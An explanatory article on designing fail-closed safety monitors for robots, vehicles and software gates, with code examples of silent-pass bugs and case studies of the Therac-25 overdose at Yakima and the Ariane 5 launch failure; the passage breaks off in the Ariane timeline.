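# Fail-Closed Safety Checks in Autonomous Systems

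## What it means for a safety check to fail closed

In autonomous machines such as robots, driverless trains and self-driving cars, a safety check fails closed if the system treats a missing result as if the check had found a danger. Suppose a grocery delivery robot runs a dozen checks before each trip, covering its brakes, battery, wheel motors and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The lidar check crashes during start-up, and the other eleven report no problem. The program that collects the results does not fail closed, so it counts zero violations, shows the operator a clean screen and lets the robot go. The lidar may well be working, but nobody knows, and the screen looks the same as it would if the check had passed.

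The program that collects the results is a *safety monitor*, a component that judges whether a system may continue or whether a proposed action may go ahead. It is separate from the component that proposes the action. In the robot, a route planner proposes the trip and the monitor permits or refuses it. The result of each check is a *verdict* of pass, fail or *unknown*. The verdict should be unknown when a check did not run, had no valid input, or cannot judge the input it got. A *fail-closed* monitor treats unknown as a violation, so it would have kept the robot in the depot. A *fail-open* monitor treats unknown as a pass. If it does this without alerting anyone, the result is a *silent pass*, which is what happened here. A fail-open monitor can still report the problem. If the screen had read "lidar check did not run", the operator could have called the robot back.

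*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a very similar case in ordinary software. A release pipeline, the chain of automatic steps that new code goes through before it ships, had a gate that could block a release. On the recorded run, the gate finished in 48 seconds and reported a pass, although one group of checks had run none of its two cases and another had run six of its eight. One of the databases that the checks read had never been set up in that environment, so every check that needed it raised an error and dropped out of the results. The gate counted failures only among the remaining checks, so the group with none left had zero failures and passed. This went on for about two weeks. The only outward sign of trouble was the short running time, which was easy to mistake for a good sign.

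Jeon is a single researcher writing about an anonymised system, so outsiders cannot inspect it. The paper collects nine cases of the same kind of mistake, but Jeon concedes that they don't show how common it is, since there is no record of how many codebases turned out clean. The mechanism is believable without statistics, because any rule that counts violations will pass an empty set. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the programs that run AI agents and check their work, lists 47 instances of it under the heading of absence in a catalogue of faulty gates. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), a security paper, calls the wider class a "vacuous pass", defined as an acceptance that a verifier returns although a required comparison was absent, bypassed or unexamined.

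### Saltzer and Schroeder's reason

The principle behind failing closed comes from computer security. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for systems that control who may read or change stored information. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. By default nobody has access, and the system lists the conditions for granting it. The alternative is to let everybody in except those on a list. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. A footnote on the original page, which Levchenko (2017) reproduced in *Principles* for a computer security course, traces this principle and three of the others to earlier material in *Communications of the ACM*.

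There are two arguments for refusing access by default. First, the designers of a large system will not think hard enough about every object, and refusal is the safer default for the ones they neglect. Second, mistakes in a system that refuses by default tend to come to light quickly, while mistakes in one that permits by default may go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose a clerk at an office building leaves an employee off the list of people allowed in. The employee cannot get in on Monday and complains, and the clerk corrects the list. If the building instead uses a list of people to keep out, and the clerk forgets to add someone who has just lost their job, that person walks in and nobody complains, because nothing unusual seems to have happened.

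Jeon's gate is an example of this. While it permitted releases by default, its results were green for two weeks, so nobody had a reason to investigate. The repair added a third value, "unable to determine", which blocked the release. The next run turned red on six of the eight checks, the same six that the gate had been passing all along.

Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about access to files, but *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) applies their principle to tools that use AI to search program code for security holes. Such a tool has to protect coverage, so its safe default is to analyze the code or raise a flag, and it must give a reason for every piece of code it skips. It also has to report "not analyzed" and "clean" as separate results. The robot's monitor needed the same distinction, because it displayed a lidar check that found nothing and a lidar check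 that never ran in the same way.

*Bounded Loops* offers some evidence against the claim that wrong refusals come to light by themselves. It reports that people who write gates document where their gate is too permissive but don't notice where it is too strict. So the argument from 1975 seems to depend on someone, such as a customer waiting for groceries, who minds the refusal and can report it. Saltzer and Schroeder also recognized that refusal can do harm. They counted "unauthorized denial of use", where someone stops a rightful user from getting at information, as one of three kinds of security violation, and they offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

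### Fail-safe, fail-silent, fail-fast and fail-operational

The name "fail-safe defaults" has caused some confusion because elsewhere in engineering, a *fail-safe* device is one whose failure causes little or no harm. On many railways, for example, a signal arm raised at an angle means "clear" and a horizontal arm means "stop". If the cable that holds the arm up breaks, gravity drops it to "stop" and trains halt. Fail-closed describes a decision rule, which is to refuse when the answer is missing, even if refusing leads to a bad outcome. An electric door lock that stays shut in a power cut has failed closed. This suits a bank vault at night but traps people in a burning building, where a fail-safe lock would open.

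Other terms describe how a component behaves after an internal fault. A *fail-silent* component gives either a correct result or none. One way to build it is to have two processors do the same calculation and send the answer only if they agree. This keeps wrong data out of the system, but it turns every internal fault into a missing message, which the rest of the system must be designed to handle. If the monitor receiving the messages fails open, the fail-silent design is wasted. A *fail-fast* component stops and reports an error at the first sign of trouble. For example, a robot's navigation program might check for its map file at start-up and halt with an error if the file is missing, rather than fail when the robot is halfway across a road.

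A *fail-operational* system keeps performing a safety-critical function after a fault, usually because it has redundant components. An aircraft may carry three inertial navigation units so that if one unit's readings differ from those of the other two, the aircraft can ignore that unit and keep flying. Aircraft need this because they cannot stop in mid-air. A fail-closed monitor withholds permission to act, which is useful only if the machine has an acceptable alternative.

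### Where the machine ends up

Staying put is acceptable for a robot standing in its depot, but an acceptable response is harder to find once a robot is moving or holding something. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) gives examples from the home: braking hard may spill a hot drink, dropping an object may hurt someone, and freezing in mid-movement may make the robot unstable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore separates the decision to withhold permission for a movement from the choice of what to do instead. In its example, a robot carrying a mug is not allowed to enter a restricted area. The robot could rest the mug on a surface instead, but only if a suitable one is within reach. Even then, it has to check that the area is clear and the mug is stable before proposing its next move.

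BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines the term for road vehicles as the stable, stopped state to which a driver or an automated driving system brings a vehicle to lower the risk of a crash or other loss when the trip cannot continue. The cause might be a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, or a road or weather condition the system cannot handle. The vehicle reaches this state through a minimal risk manoeuvre. ISO (2024), the international standards organisation, sorts these manoeuvres into types. In a straight stop the vehicle brakes without steering to follow the lane, in an in-lane stop it keeps to its lane while braking, and in a road-shoulder stop it moves out of traffic.

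These end states are not equally safe, and the standards do not settle which of them count as a "minimal risk condition." SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the widely used levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, includes a diagram of a Level 4 vehicle reaching a minimal risk condition after a complete loss of power. It uses "failure mitigation strategy" instead for a Level 3 vehicle, whose user must be ready to take over, that stops in its lane after the user fails to respond. The title of a gloss published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous.

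The United Nations has since taken up the idea, calling it a "mitigated" rather than "minimal" risk condition. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The regulation was still a draft in July and will count as adopted unless countries object within six months, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance on the rules, gives the expected end state as fully stopped with the parking brake on, and notes that the requirements do not specify how the vehicle gets there. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal on incident reporting, observed that the text did not require a report when a vehicle reached the condition in an unsafe place. A vehicle can thus comply with the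 rule and still be stopped somewhere dangerous. It can also make a *false stop*, which is a stop or refusal when continuing would have been safe. A false stop can block a road as thoroughly as a justified one.

### Four ways a check passes silently

*RegenHarness* (2026), a design for software that supervises robots, states the fail-closed rule: missing evidence, a missing verifier, stale context or an unresolved condition "must not be coerced into success". The rule covers only unknown verdicts, so a fail-closed monitor will still accept a pass that a check wrongly returns on good data. Jeon's repaired gate still had this weakness, and later work on the same system found a detector that was firing with a margin of 0.000177 percentage points but looked from outside like any other healthy detector. An unknown verdict can become a pass in four ways: the check was absent, it switched itself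 off, it met something it could not judge, or its report did not reach its destination.

*The check was never installed, or something skipped it.* This is the delivery robot's case. Other examples are an optional check that the buyer did not order and a check that an engineer turned off for a test and forgot to turn back on. Tools that search code for security holes also skip checks when they limit how many files they examine. They leave out the files beyond the limit, and the result looks the same as if they had found those files clean. An absent check is hard to notice because it produces no error. The monitor can detect the absence only by comparing the reports it received with a *required-check list*, fixed in advance, of every check that must report.

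*The input was invalid and the check suppressed itself.* Suppose rain fills the lidar's data with false echoes. An engineer may have set the obstacle check to report nothing when the data look bad, because operators soon ignore a check that raises an alarm at every shower. The monitor may then treat the missing report as "no obstacle". The condition that ruins the data can also make driving more dangerous. Heavy rain, for example, both blinds the sensor and lengthens the braking distance, so the check may stop reporting just when the robot most needs it. Jeon's gate went wrong through a series of similarly sensible choices, in which one step turned an error into a warning, the next recorded the affected checks as unavailable, and each worked as its author intended.

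*The check received an input it could not evaluate.* The check runs and the sensor works, but the check encounters an *unsupported input*, meaning a sensor, object or condition it was not built to evaluate. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* explains that most filters that screen a robot's actions rely on their designers already knowing the relevant hazards. A check that measures the distance to pedestrians and cars may have no rule for a rope strung across the pavement at knee height, so it reports no violation as long as no pedestrian or car is too close. This is probably the hardest of the four failures to repair, because there is no missing message for a monitor to detect. The check itself must be able to return "unknown", and its designers must have planned for inputs they had not foreseen.

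*The report was lost, stale or misread.* One of the code-searching tools in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* asks a language model whether a piece of code is vulnerable and treats the code as safe unless the reply begins with "TRUE", even if the reply is an error message. Another tool merges a new finding into an older record of the same type and title, and if the old record was marked "fixed", the merged record keeps that status.

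A report is *stale* when it is older than the time for which it can be trusted, and on a moving machine that time is short. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) explains why for lidar. The robot stores the positions of the nearest obstacles at each scan, and as soon as it moves, those positions are out of date. The paper proposes a rule of thumb, by analogy with a theorem about sampling signals:

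action time > 2 × signal period

At ten scans a second, the period is 0.1 seconds, so an action should last more than 0.2 seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second covers 15 centimetres between scans. At one scan a second, it covers 1.5 metres, and the action should last more than two seconds. But the rule works only if the scans keep coming. If they stop and the monitor keeps reading the last one, and that scan showed a clear path, the monitor will keep finding the path clear for as long as the robot moves.

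## How a monitor is built so that a missing answer counts as a failure

A delivery robot's monitor has to combine the results of a dozen checks into one decision about whether the robot may leave the depot. If each check can only pass or fail, the rule is obvious, since one failure is enough to keep the robot in. The rule is harder to choose when a check can also return unknown, because someone has to decide whether the robot may leave with eleven passes and one unknown.

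A monitor can combine the results of its checks using a rule from the logician Stephen Kleene. The combined result is fail if any check fails, unknown if none fails but at least one is unknown, and pass only if every check passes. A fail-closed monitor grants permission only if the combined result is pass. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) applies Kleene's rule to monitors whose messages may arrive late, out of order or not at all.

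Fail outranks unknown because no later message can change the result. Suppose the brake check has failed and the lidar check hasn't reported yet. The robot stays put whether the lidar check passes or fails. Basin and colleagues designed their logic so that filling a gap in the monitor's information never reverses a definite verdict. The monitor can therefore report a failure immediately, without waiting for the remaining checks.

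Unknown and fail both keep the robot in the depot, but telling them apart is useful because they call for different repairs. A failed brake check sends a mechanic to the brakes, while an unknown result sends a technician to the brake sensor or its software. If the screen shows "brake failure" each time a cable comes loose, the mechanic will soon stop trusting the warning.

### Missing data and an undecided future

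Runtime verification, the field that compares running systems with formally written rules, already has a third verdict that is easy to confuse with this one. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) gives the usual definition. The monitor returns "true" if every possible continuation of the events recorded so far satisfies the rule, "false" if every continuation breaks it, and "?" otherwise.

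If the rule is that the robot never hits anyone, the verdict is still "?" after an hour without a collision, because the robot could still hit someone. While the robot is running, the verdict can change at any time, but only to "false". A monitor that withheld permission on every "?" of this kind would never let the robot move.

Data is missing when the monitor has no report of a past or present event. Basin and colleagues point out that the usual third verdict assumes the monitor has seen every action up to now, which is false when a component crashes or a network drops messages. Standard monitors then go wrong, according to Ferrando and Malvone, because they treat a fact as false when it is absent from the record.

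Ferrando and Malvone use the example of a simulated rover that inspects waste barrels in a nuclear facility. One rule forbids the rover to abandon its mission and return to base if there is no gamma radiation. In a sample record, the rover heads back at the third step, no gamma reading appears, and the standard monitor reports a violation. But if the radiation sensor had lost that reading, the rover may have been right to turn back. Treating a lost reading as "no radiation" can also be dangerous, because a rule that orders the rover home at high radiation would not trigger. Ferrando and Malvone therefore store two possible entries for each fact, one for "gamma present" and one for "gamma absent". If the record contains neither, the monitor has no information and can return an answer that reflects this.

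Each check in a permission monitor should therefore test a present condition using data already available. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) derive such a check from the broader aim that a factory robot must not collide with a human. The check compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser has detected. This comparison has a yes or no answer at every moment, so the check needs to return unknown only when the laser data are absent or unusable.

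### How an empty list and a NaN slip through

The rule is simple enough, but some ordinary lines of code break it without looking wrong. Here is a monitor that collects results and looks for failures:

```
if count(failures in results) == 0:
    go
```

If no check has reported, `results` is empty, it contains no failures, and the robot goes. Rewriting the condition as "if all results are passes" doesn't help, because "all" is true of an empty list in most programming languages. *Bounded Loops* describes a release test with this flaw, which checked whether everything a program printed belonged to an expected set. The program crashed and printed nothing, and the test passed because an empty set is a subset of any set.

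Jeon's release gate contained a relative of the same mistake. It combined the results into one outcome and then asked whether that outcome was equal to "false". When nothing had run, the outcome was a marker for "no answer", which isn't equal to "false", so the gate passed. The repair was to ask whether the outcome was anything other than "true". For the robot, the corrected form starts from the list of checks that ought to report:

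```
go = (REQUIRED is not empty)
for name in REQUIRED:
    if results[name] is absent or results[name] != PASS:
        go = false
```

The first line is there because the loop would otherwise approve a robot whose required list was itself empty.

The other trap is a special value called NaN, for "not a number". Computers produce it when a calculation has no meaningful answer, such as zero divided by zero, and some sensor software uses it to mark an invalid reading. Under the arithmetic standard that nearly all processors follow, NaN is neither less than 0.5 nor greater than 0.5. Both comparisons come out false. So consider two ways of telling a robot to stop for obstacles:

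```
if distance < limit: stop              # NaN: never stops
if not (distance >= limit): stop       # NaN: stops
```

For ordinary numbers the two lines do the same thing. With NaN, the first finds no proof of danger and drives on, and the second finds no proof of clearance and stops. The second line is safe but still treats an invalid reading as an obstacle, so a better check tests the data before it makes the comparison:

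```
if distance is not a valid number: verdict = UNKNOWN
else if distance < limit:          verdict = FAIL
else:                              verdict = PASS
```

NaN can also be lost before any comparison. The C language's `fmin` function, which returns the smaller of two numbers, ignores a NaN and returns the other number. A program that uses it to find the nearest of 360 lidar distances will return 8 metres if one reading is 8 metres and the other 359 are NaN. The check therefore has to count the valid readings as well, and return unknown if there are too few.

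### The Therac-25 at Yakima

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave one patient an overdose because zero in one of its software variables meant "skip the check". The machine, made by the Canadian company AECL, treated cancer patients with electrons or X-rays under computer control. A turntable inside it moved different equipment into the path of the beam. In the field-light position, the turntable put a mirror in the path so that staff could use ordinary light to see where the beam would fall. Nobody was supposed to turn on the beam in that position.

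*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs a radiation treatment at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State on 17 January 1987. The patient was to receive 86 rads. After two small exposures to check the aim on film, the operator rotated the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned it to the treatment position. The console displayed "beam ready", and he turned on the beam. It shut off after five or six seconds, and the console showed no dose. Because the machine had only paused, he could press one key to proceed, and did. The machine paused again, and the patient reported a burning feeling in the chest.

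AECL later estimated that each exposure under these conditions would deliver 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer and died in April from complications related to the overdose.

The flaw was in how the software decided whether to check the turntable. While the machine was setting up, one routine ran several hundred times, each time adding one to a variable called Class3. A second routine checked the position of the equipment on the turntable only if Class3 was not zero. But Class3 was stored in a single byte, which can hold no number above 255, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command just as Class3 rolled over, so the check did not run, and the beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path.

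The software had a second weakness besides the counter. It recorded faults in another variable, F$mal, and allowed treatment to begin when F$mal was zero. F$mal could be zero because the position check had found nothing wrong or because the check had not run. The delivery robot's clean screen was ambiguous in the same way.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the accident and found no fault in any of their tests. If an operator gives the command on a random pass, the chance of hitting the rollover is 1 in 256, so a tester who tries it fifty times will probably see nothing wrong.

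AECL's software fix was to set Class3 to a fixed nonzero number on every pass instead of counting up. This removed the rollover, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't think it was enough. One of its directors wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not find every way the software might fail, and that he was not convinced it was free of other dangerous glitches. The FDA asked for a hardware interlock that would keep the beam off unless the turntable was in the right place. AECL added one, along with a sensor to measure the turntable's position independently and a circuit to cut the beam after a single excessive pulse. A clinic in Vancouver had already fitted its own interlock to check another quantity, which AECL had called redundant.

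### Building the monitor step by step

A monitor that avoids these mistakes starts with its *required-check list*. The designers should derive the list from the description of the machine, because a list that the monitor compiles from the checks that started will omit any that didn't. Jeon's repaired gate likewise takes its expected number of cases from the case definitions, so that number rises whenever somebody adds a case. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on auditing automatically generated robot supervisors, applies a similar rule to single actions. If the supervisor is waiting for an action to finish and the next step contains none of that action's possible outcomes, the audit records a violation.

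A check can be on the list, run on time and still examine nothing. Reports should therefore include how much each check examined, and a lidar check that passes after examining zero points should count as unknown. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) gives some evidence for this from programs that play computer games, which an AI coding system wrote with built-in checks. The checks missed many failures because they covered too little of what the programs recorded. Applying a more sophisticated alarm rule to the same results did not recover the missed failures, but recording how often each check applied recovered most of them. Games are very different from a robot on a pavement, but the reasoning still applies because no rule for combining results can restore information that the checks never collected.

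Next, each check should declare its *sensor support*, meaning the sensors, objects and conditions that it can judge. If a technician replaces the robot's colour camera with a thermal one, the monitor can compare the new camera with the declaration and return unknown. Unfamiliar objects are harder to detect. Ferreira and colleagues mention an image-recognition model that had learned to label street scenes using a fixed set of categories that didn't include "dog", so it had no correct label for a dog crossing the road. One common remedy is to let the model reject an input instead of forcing it into a category, and the monitor should report that rejection as unknown. But a model can also mislabel an unfamiliar object with high confidence, and then the monitor will receive a pass.

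Each report also needs a time limit. It should include the time the sensor took the measurement, because a newly sent report can contain an old reading. The monitor should also reject a report with a future timestamp, since this shows that two clocks disagree. Basin and colleagues make the related point that a monitor's conclusions are only as reliable as the timestamps it receives.

When the monitor refuses, it should give a *reason code* for every violation, such as MISSING, UNSUPPORTED, STALE, INVALID or FAILED. The code shows what needs repair, and other machines may need it too. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) criticizes ASTM F3269, an aviation standard described below, for having no mechanism to tell the rest of a swarm why one drone's monitor took over. The other drones can replan better if they know whether their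 neighbour has lost a motor or a radio link.

The stop should also be *latched*, so that it holds until someone has dealt with the cause and reset it. Without a latch, a loose cable that reconnects every few seconds will let the robot lurch forward each time. At Yakima, the operator could resume treatment with one key after the machine had shut itself down. After earlier accidents in Tyler, Texas, AECL had proposed that many malfunctions should suspend treatment rather than pause it, but it had not yet installed the changes. One of its managers told the FDA that the planned changes would have prevented the Yakima overdose. But latching also means that a single lost message can take a robot out of service. A reasonable compromise is to allow a few retries while the robot is standing in its depot, and to latch at once if it is moving.

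Put together, the steps look like this:

```
function decide(required, reports, now):
    reasons = empty list
    if required is empty: add (LIST, MISSING)

    for check in required:
        r = reports[check]
        if r is absent:
            add (check, MISSING)
        else if r.sensor is not in check.supported:
            add (check, UNSUPPORTED)
        else if not (0 <= now - r.measured_at <= check.max_age):
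            add (check, STALE)
        else if r.verdict is FAIL:
            add (check, FAILED)
        else if r.verdict is not PASS or r.items_examined is 0:
            add (check, INVALID)

    if reasons is not empty: latched = true
    if latched: return REFUSE, reasons
    return PERMIT
```

The loop records a reason code for a check unless its report arrived, came from a supported sensor, was recent and contained a real pass. The age test is written as "not (… <= …)" so that a NaN timestamp counts as stale.

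Finally, the designers should remove each check in turn and see whether the monitor still refuses. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* shows how much ordinary testing can miss. Its author took a program that verifies packages of evidence and found 112 statements that could reject a package. He deleted them one at a time and reran the tests. In 75 cases all the tests still passed, so they did not check whether that rejection worked. He then fixed four known forgeries and added tests for them, but this barely helped, and the tests caught only 39 of 119 deletions. Writing a test for each rejection raised this to 112 of 119, although some of that increase was inevitable because each new test targeted one deletion. These are one developer's measurements of his own software. He also admits that on seven occasions his measuring tools reported success while measuring nothing,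 including one perfect score.

For each of the robot's 20 checks, separate tests should withhold the report, delay it, corrupt it, and send it from an unsupported sensor. Each of these 80 tests should end in a refusal with the right reason code. Jeon recommends another test in which none of the checks produces a result, because a violation counter gets this case wrong. The tests must also include one in which everything is in order and the monitor permits the trip, since otherwise a monitor that always refuses would pass them all.

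### What the two rules do with the same reports

Suppose the robot has five required checks. The brakes, battery and wheel motors passed. The lidar check crashed at start-up and sent nothing. The camera check sent a report, but somebody has fitted a thermal camera that the check doesn't support.

| Check | What the monitor receives | Fail-open monitor | Fail-closed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | pass | no violation | pass |
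| Battery | pass | no violation | pass |
| Wheel motors | pass | no violation | pass |
| Lidar | nothing | not counted | unknown, MISSING |
| Camera | report from an unsupported camera | not counted | unknown, UNSUPPORTED |
| Result | | 0 violations, robot goes | unknown, robot stays |

The fail-open monitor releases a robot that may be unable to detect obstacles with either sensor, while the fail-closed monitor holds it back and gives the technician two things to fix. If the brake check had also failed, the overall verdict would have been "fail", and the technician would still have received the lidar and camera codes.

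A monitor that fails closed refuses more trips as checks are added. Suppose there are 20 checks, and each fails to report on 0.1% of trips, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 report is 0.999 to the 20th power, or about 98%, so at least one report is missing on about 2% of trips. An operator that runs 1,000 trips a day must either refuse about 20 of them or let those robots start with a check missing.

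Most of the refusals would be false stops. Suppose each component is faulty on one trip in 10,000, independently of whether its check reports. A missing check would then coincide with a fault in the component it covers about once in 500,000 trips, or once every 500 days. In that time the fail-closed monitor would have refused about 10,000 trips. That could still be worthwhile if the fault would leave a robot without brakes in a crowd, but a manager might understandably be tempted to switch the rule off.

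But the assumption that faults and missing reports are unrelated is often wrong. Water that gets into a lidar can ruin the sensor and stop its check from reporting. If half of all faults also stop their own check from reporting, about one trip in 1,000 has both a fault and a missing report, which is one a day for this operator. The monitor would then refuse about 21 trips a day, and one of those refusals would be correct. That is much better than one in 10,000, so an operator should probably find out why its reports go missing before deciding how to handle them.

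Operators can also reduce false stops while keeping the rule. If the missing reports are momentary glitches and the monitor repeats each failed request once, the chance that a check gets no report both times falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million. With 20 checks per trip, the monitor would then refuse about one trip in 50,000.

### Command, monitor and recovery

A monitor's answer is useless if the robot can drive off without it. *Command-and-monitor* designs, also called doer/checker designs, deal with this by putting the monitor between the planner and the motors. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation* (Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević) describes one for self-driving cars. The commander plans a path. The monitor does its own processing of the sensor data to work out which areas are free, and a separate checker compares the two. If the path lies entirely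 within the free space, the checker forwards it to the brakes and steering. Otherwise it forwards nothing, and the car switches to a backup system.

This layout is fail-closed because a path can reach the wheels only through the checker. If the checker crashes and sends nothing, the path is blocked, just as if the checker had rejected it. The formal proof by Mehmed and colleagues depends on this, since it assumes that a broken checker sends an empty path and that only one part of the system fails at a time. The second assumption needs care in practice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that components meant to back each other up may share software, calibration or a power supply, so one fault can disable both.

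Mehmed and colleagues were mainly concerned with false stops. The monitor is simpler than the commander, so it draws the space around an obstacle less precisely and may reject a safe path. If the car then brakes suddenly, the vehicle behind may hit it. They solve this by sending the monitor's map of free space to the commander, which then plans only within the area that is free according to both. The ride may be less comfortable, because the car keeps further from obstacles than it needs to, but the checker will not reject a path merely because the monitor's map is coarser.

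ASTM (2021), an American standards organisation, calls this kind of arrangement run-time assurance in its aviation standard F3269. A "complex function" that nobody has been able to verify fully, such as an autopilot based on machine learning, flies the aircraft. A safety monitor watches the function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the monitor detects that the function is malfunctioning or heading for an unsafe state, it disengages the function and starts a recovery function. The standard also covers a switch between the two functions and an input manager, which sits between the sensors and the rest of the assurance system.

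The input manager is the natural place to test whether data are present, valid and recent before the monitor uses them. A monitor without valid data can't meet the "determines that" condition, so designers who want the system to fail closed have to make "unable to determine" a separate trigger for the switch.

The recovery function matters as much as the monitor because the system must be safe after it switches. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a version of F3269 with several recovery functions and a switch that chooses among them. For example, a drone might still be able to hover without its camera but might do better to land if it loses its position sensor. The paper also describes nested designs, with separate protection for keeping the aircraft stable, following waypoints and planning the mission.

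All of this assumes that the monitor is more trustworthy than the function it guards. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) requires engineers to verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to a higher standard than the complex function. This is achievable for a monitor that compares two distances. It is much harder if the monitor has to recognise unfamiliar objects, because it may then need machine learning of its own and be as difficult to verify as the function it guards. Ferreira and colleagues describe this problem in emergency braking. A laser alone can't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving car, so a simple monitor would have to stop for everything, and telling the two apart requires a more complex monitor.

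### Who checks the monitor

A broken monitor can go unnoticed for a long time, because a working machine runs just as well without one. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, calls such a defect a *latent fault*. No safety mechanism detects it, the driver doesn't notice it, and it does harm only when another fault occurs. If the part of a car that checks the steering motor fails, the car will drive normally until the steering motor fails too.

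ISO 26262 and IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which it descends, both ask designers to estimate how many faults their self-tests will find. The measure is *diagnostic coverage*. For dangerous failures it is:

diagnostic coverage = rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect ÷ rate of all dangerous failures

If a component suffers ten dangerous failures in a million hours and the built-in tests detect nine of them, the coverage is 90%. What happens with the tenth depends on how often somebody carries out a fuller inspection. IEC 61508 uses a simple approximation for a single component:

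average chance that it is broken when needed ≈ rate of undetected failures × time between inspections ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a fault is equally likely to occur at any point between inspections, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. Suppose a monitor fails undetected once in ten years. With yearly inspections, there's a 5% chance that it is out of order when the robot needs it, compared with about 0.014% with daily inspections.

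These figures suit parts that wear out or break at random. They are of little use for design mistakes, such as a counter that is only one byte long. In its safety analysis of the Therac-25, AECL applied a single generic failure rate to every kind of software error. Leveson and Turner objected that this was like giving the same failure rate to everything that can go wrong with a car. The Therac-25's counter reached zero on every 256th pass from the day the machine was switched on, so an hourly failure rate did not describe it.

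Three mechanisms can reveal a dead or faulty monitor while the machine is in use. A *heartbeat* is a short message that the monitor sends at regular intervals. A *watchdog* is a timer, often on a separate chip, that stops the machine or starts its recovery function unless a heartbeat resets it in time. Together they apply the fail-closed rule to the monitor itself, because a missing heartbeat triggers the stop or recovery. In a *self-test*, the monitor receives data that it should reject, and the machine may proceed only if the monitor rejects it.

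If one part of the program sends the heartbeat while another does the checking, the heartbeat can continue after the checking freezes. It's better to send the heartbeat only after the monitor has worked through the whole required-check list. Even then, the heartbeat shows only that the monitor is completing its checks, not that its answers are right. The self-test can help catch wrong answers. Before leaving the depot, the robot can feed its monitor a made-up lidar scan with an obstacle 20 centimetres ahead. If the monitor reports that the path is clear, something is wrong with it.

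Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, compares running the monitor on the machine's main computer with running it on separate hardware. On the main computer, the monitor can directly read internal data, such as processor load, and it shares a clock with the checks. On separate hardware, it will survive a crash of the main computer, but it has less information and its clock needs synchronising so that it can judge whether a report is stale.

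The watchdog also needs checking, so the chain of checks usually ends with a part simple enough for a person to test by hand. A common choice is a relay, an electrically operated switch that connects the motors to the battery only while a current holds it closed. The relay opens if a wire is cut, the battery goes flat or the watchdog stops sending its signal. The technician can test it each morning by blocking the heartbeat and checking whether the motors lose power.

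Cutting the power with a relay works for a robot on four wheels, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over. The two-legged robot's watchdog has to start a second controller that can lower the robot to the ground, and that controller needs its own power supply, sensor data and regular tests.

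## Ariane 5 in 1996 and the error message read as flight data

Like the two-legged robot, a rocket in flight will crash if the equipment that keeps it upright switches off. The first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, lost that equipment on 4 June 1996, half a minute after leaving its pad in French Guiana. Both of its navigation units detected an error and shut themselves down, as their specification required. One of them sent a diagnostic message to the flight computer, which steered by it as if it were flight data. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

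The rocket was carrying four scientific satellites, which the journalist Furniss valued at more than $500 million. The failure also cost the launcher programme an estimated 288 million ECU, the euro's predecessor, according to the European Space Agency (ESA) in *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996). ESA and its French counterpart, CNES, appointed an Inquiry Board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The Board set out its findings in July in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996).

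### From ignition to breakup

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units, which used laser gyroscopes and accelerometers to calculate which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. The active unit sent its results along a shared data line to the flight computer, which swivelled the nozzles of the main engine and the two solid-fuel boosters to keep the rocket on course. The other unit ran alongside as a backup, with identical hardware and software. If the active unit failed, the flight computer would switch to the backup, provided the backup was working.

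The trouble began in the alignment function, software that prepares the unit before launch. It calculated a value called BH, short for "horizontal bias", which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software then converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On this flight BH grew too large to fit, and the processor raised an exception, a signal that it could not complete an instruction.

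For every exception, the specification required the unit to report the failure on the data line, save a record of the circumstances in permanent memory, and shut down its processor. The backup unit failed first, so the flight computer could not switch to it when the active unit failed. Time zero in the table is the command to ignite the main engine.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The units enter flight mode, with the alignment function due to run for another 50 seconds |
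| about 7 s | The rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 s | BH overflows in the backup unit, which shuts down |
| about 0.05 s later | BH overflows in the active unit, which sends diagnostic data and shuts down |
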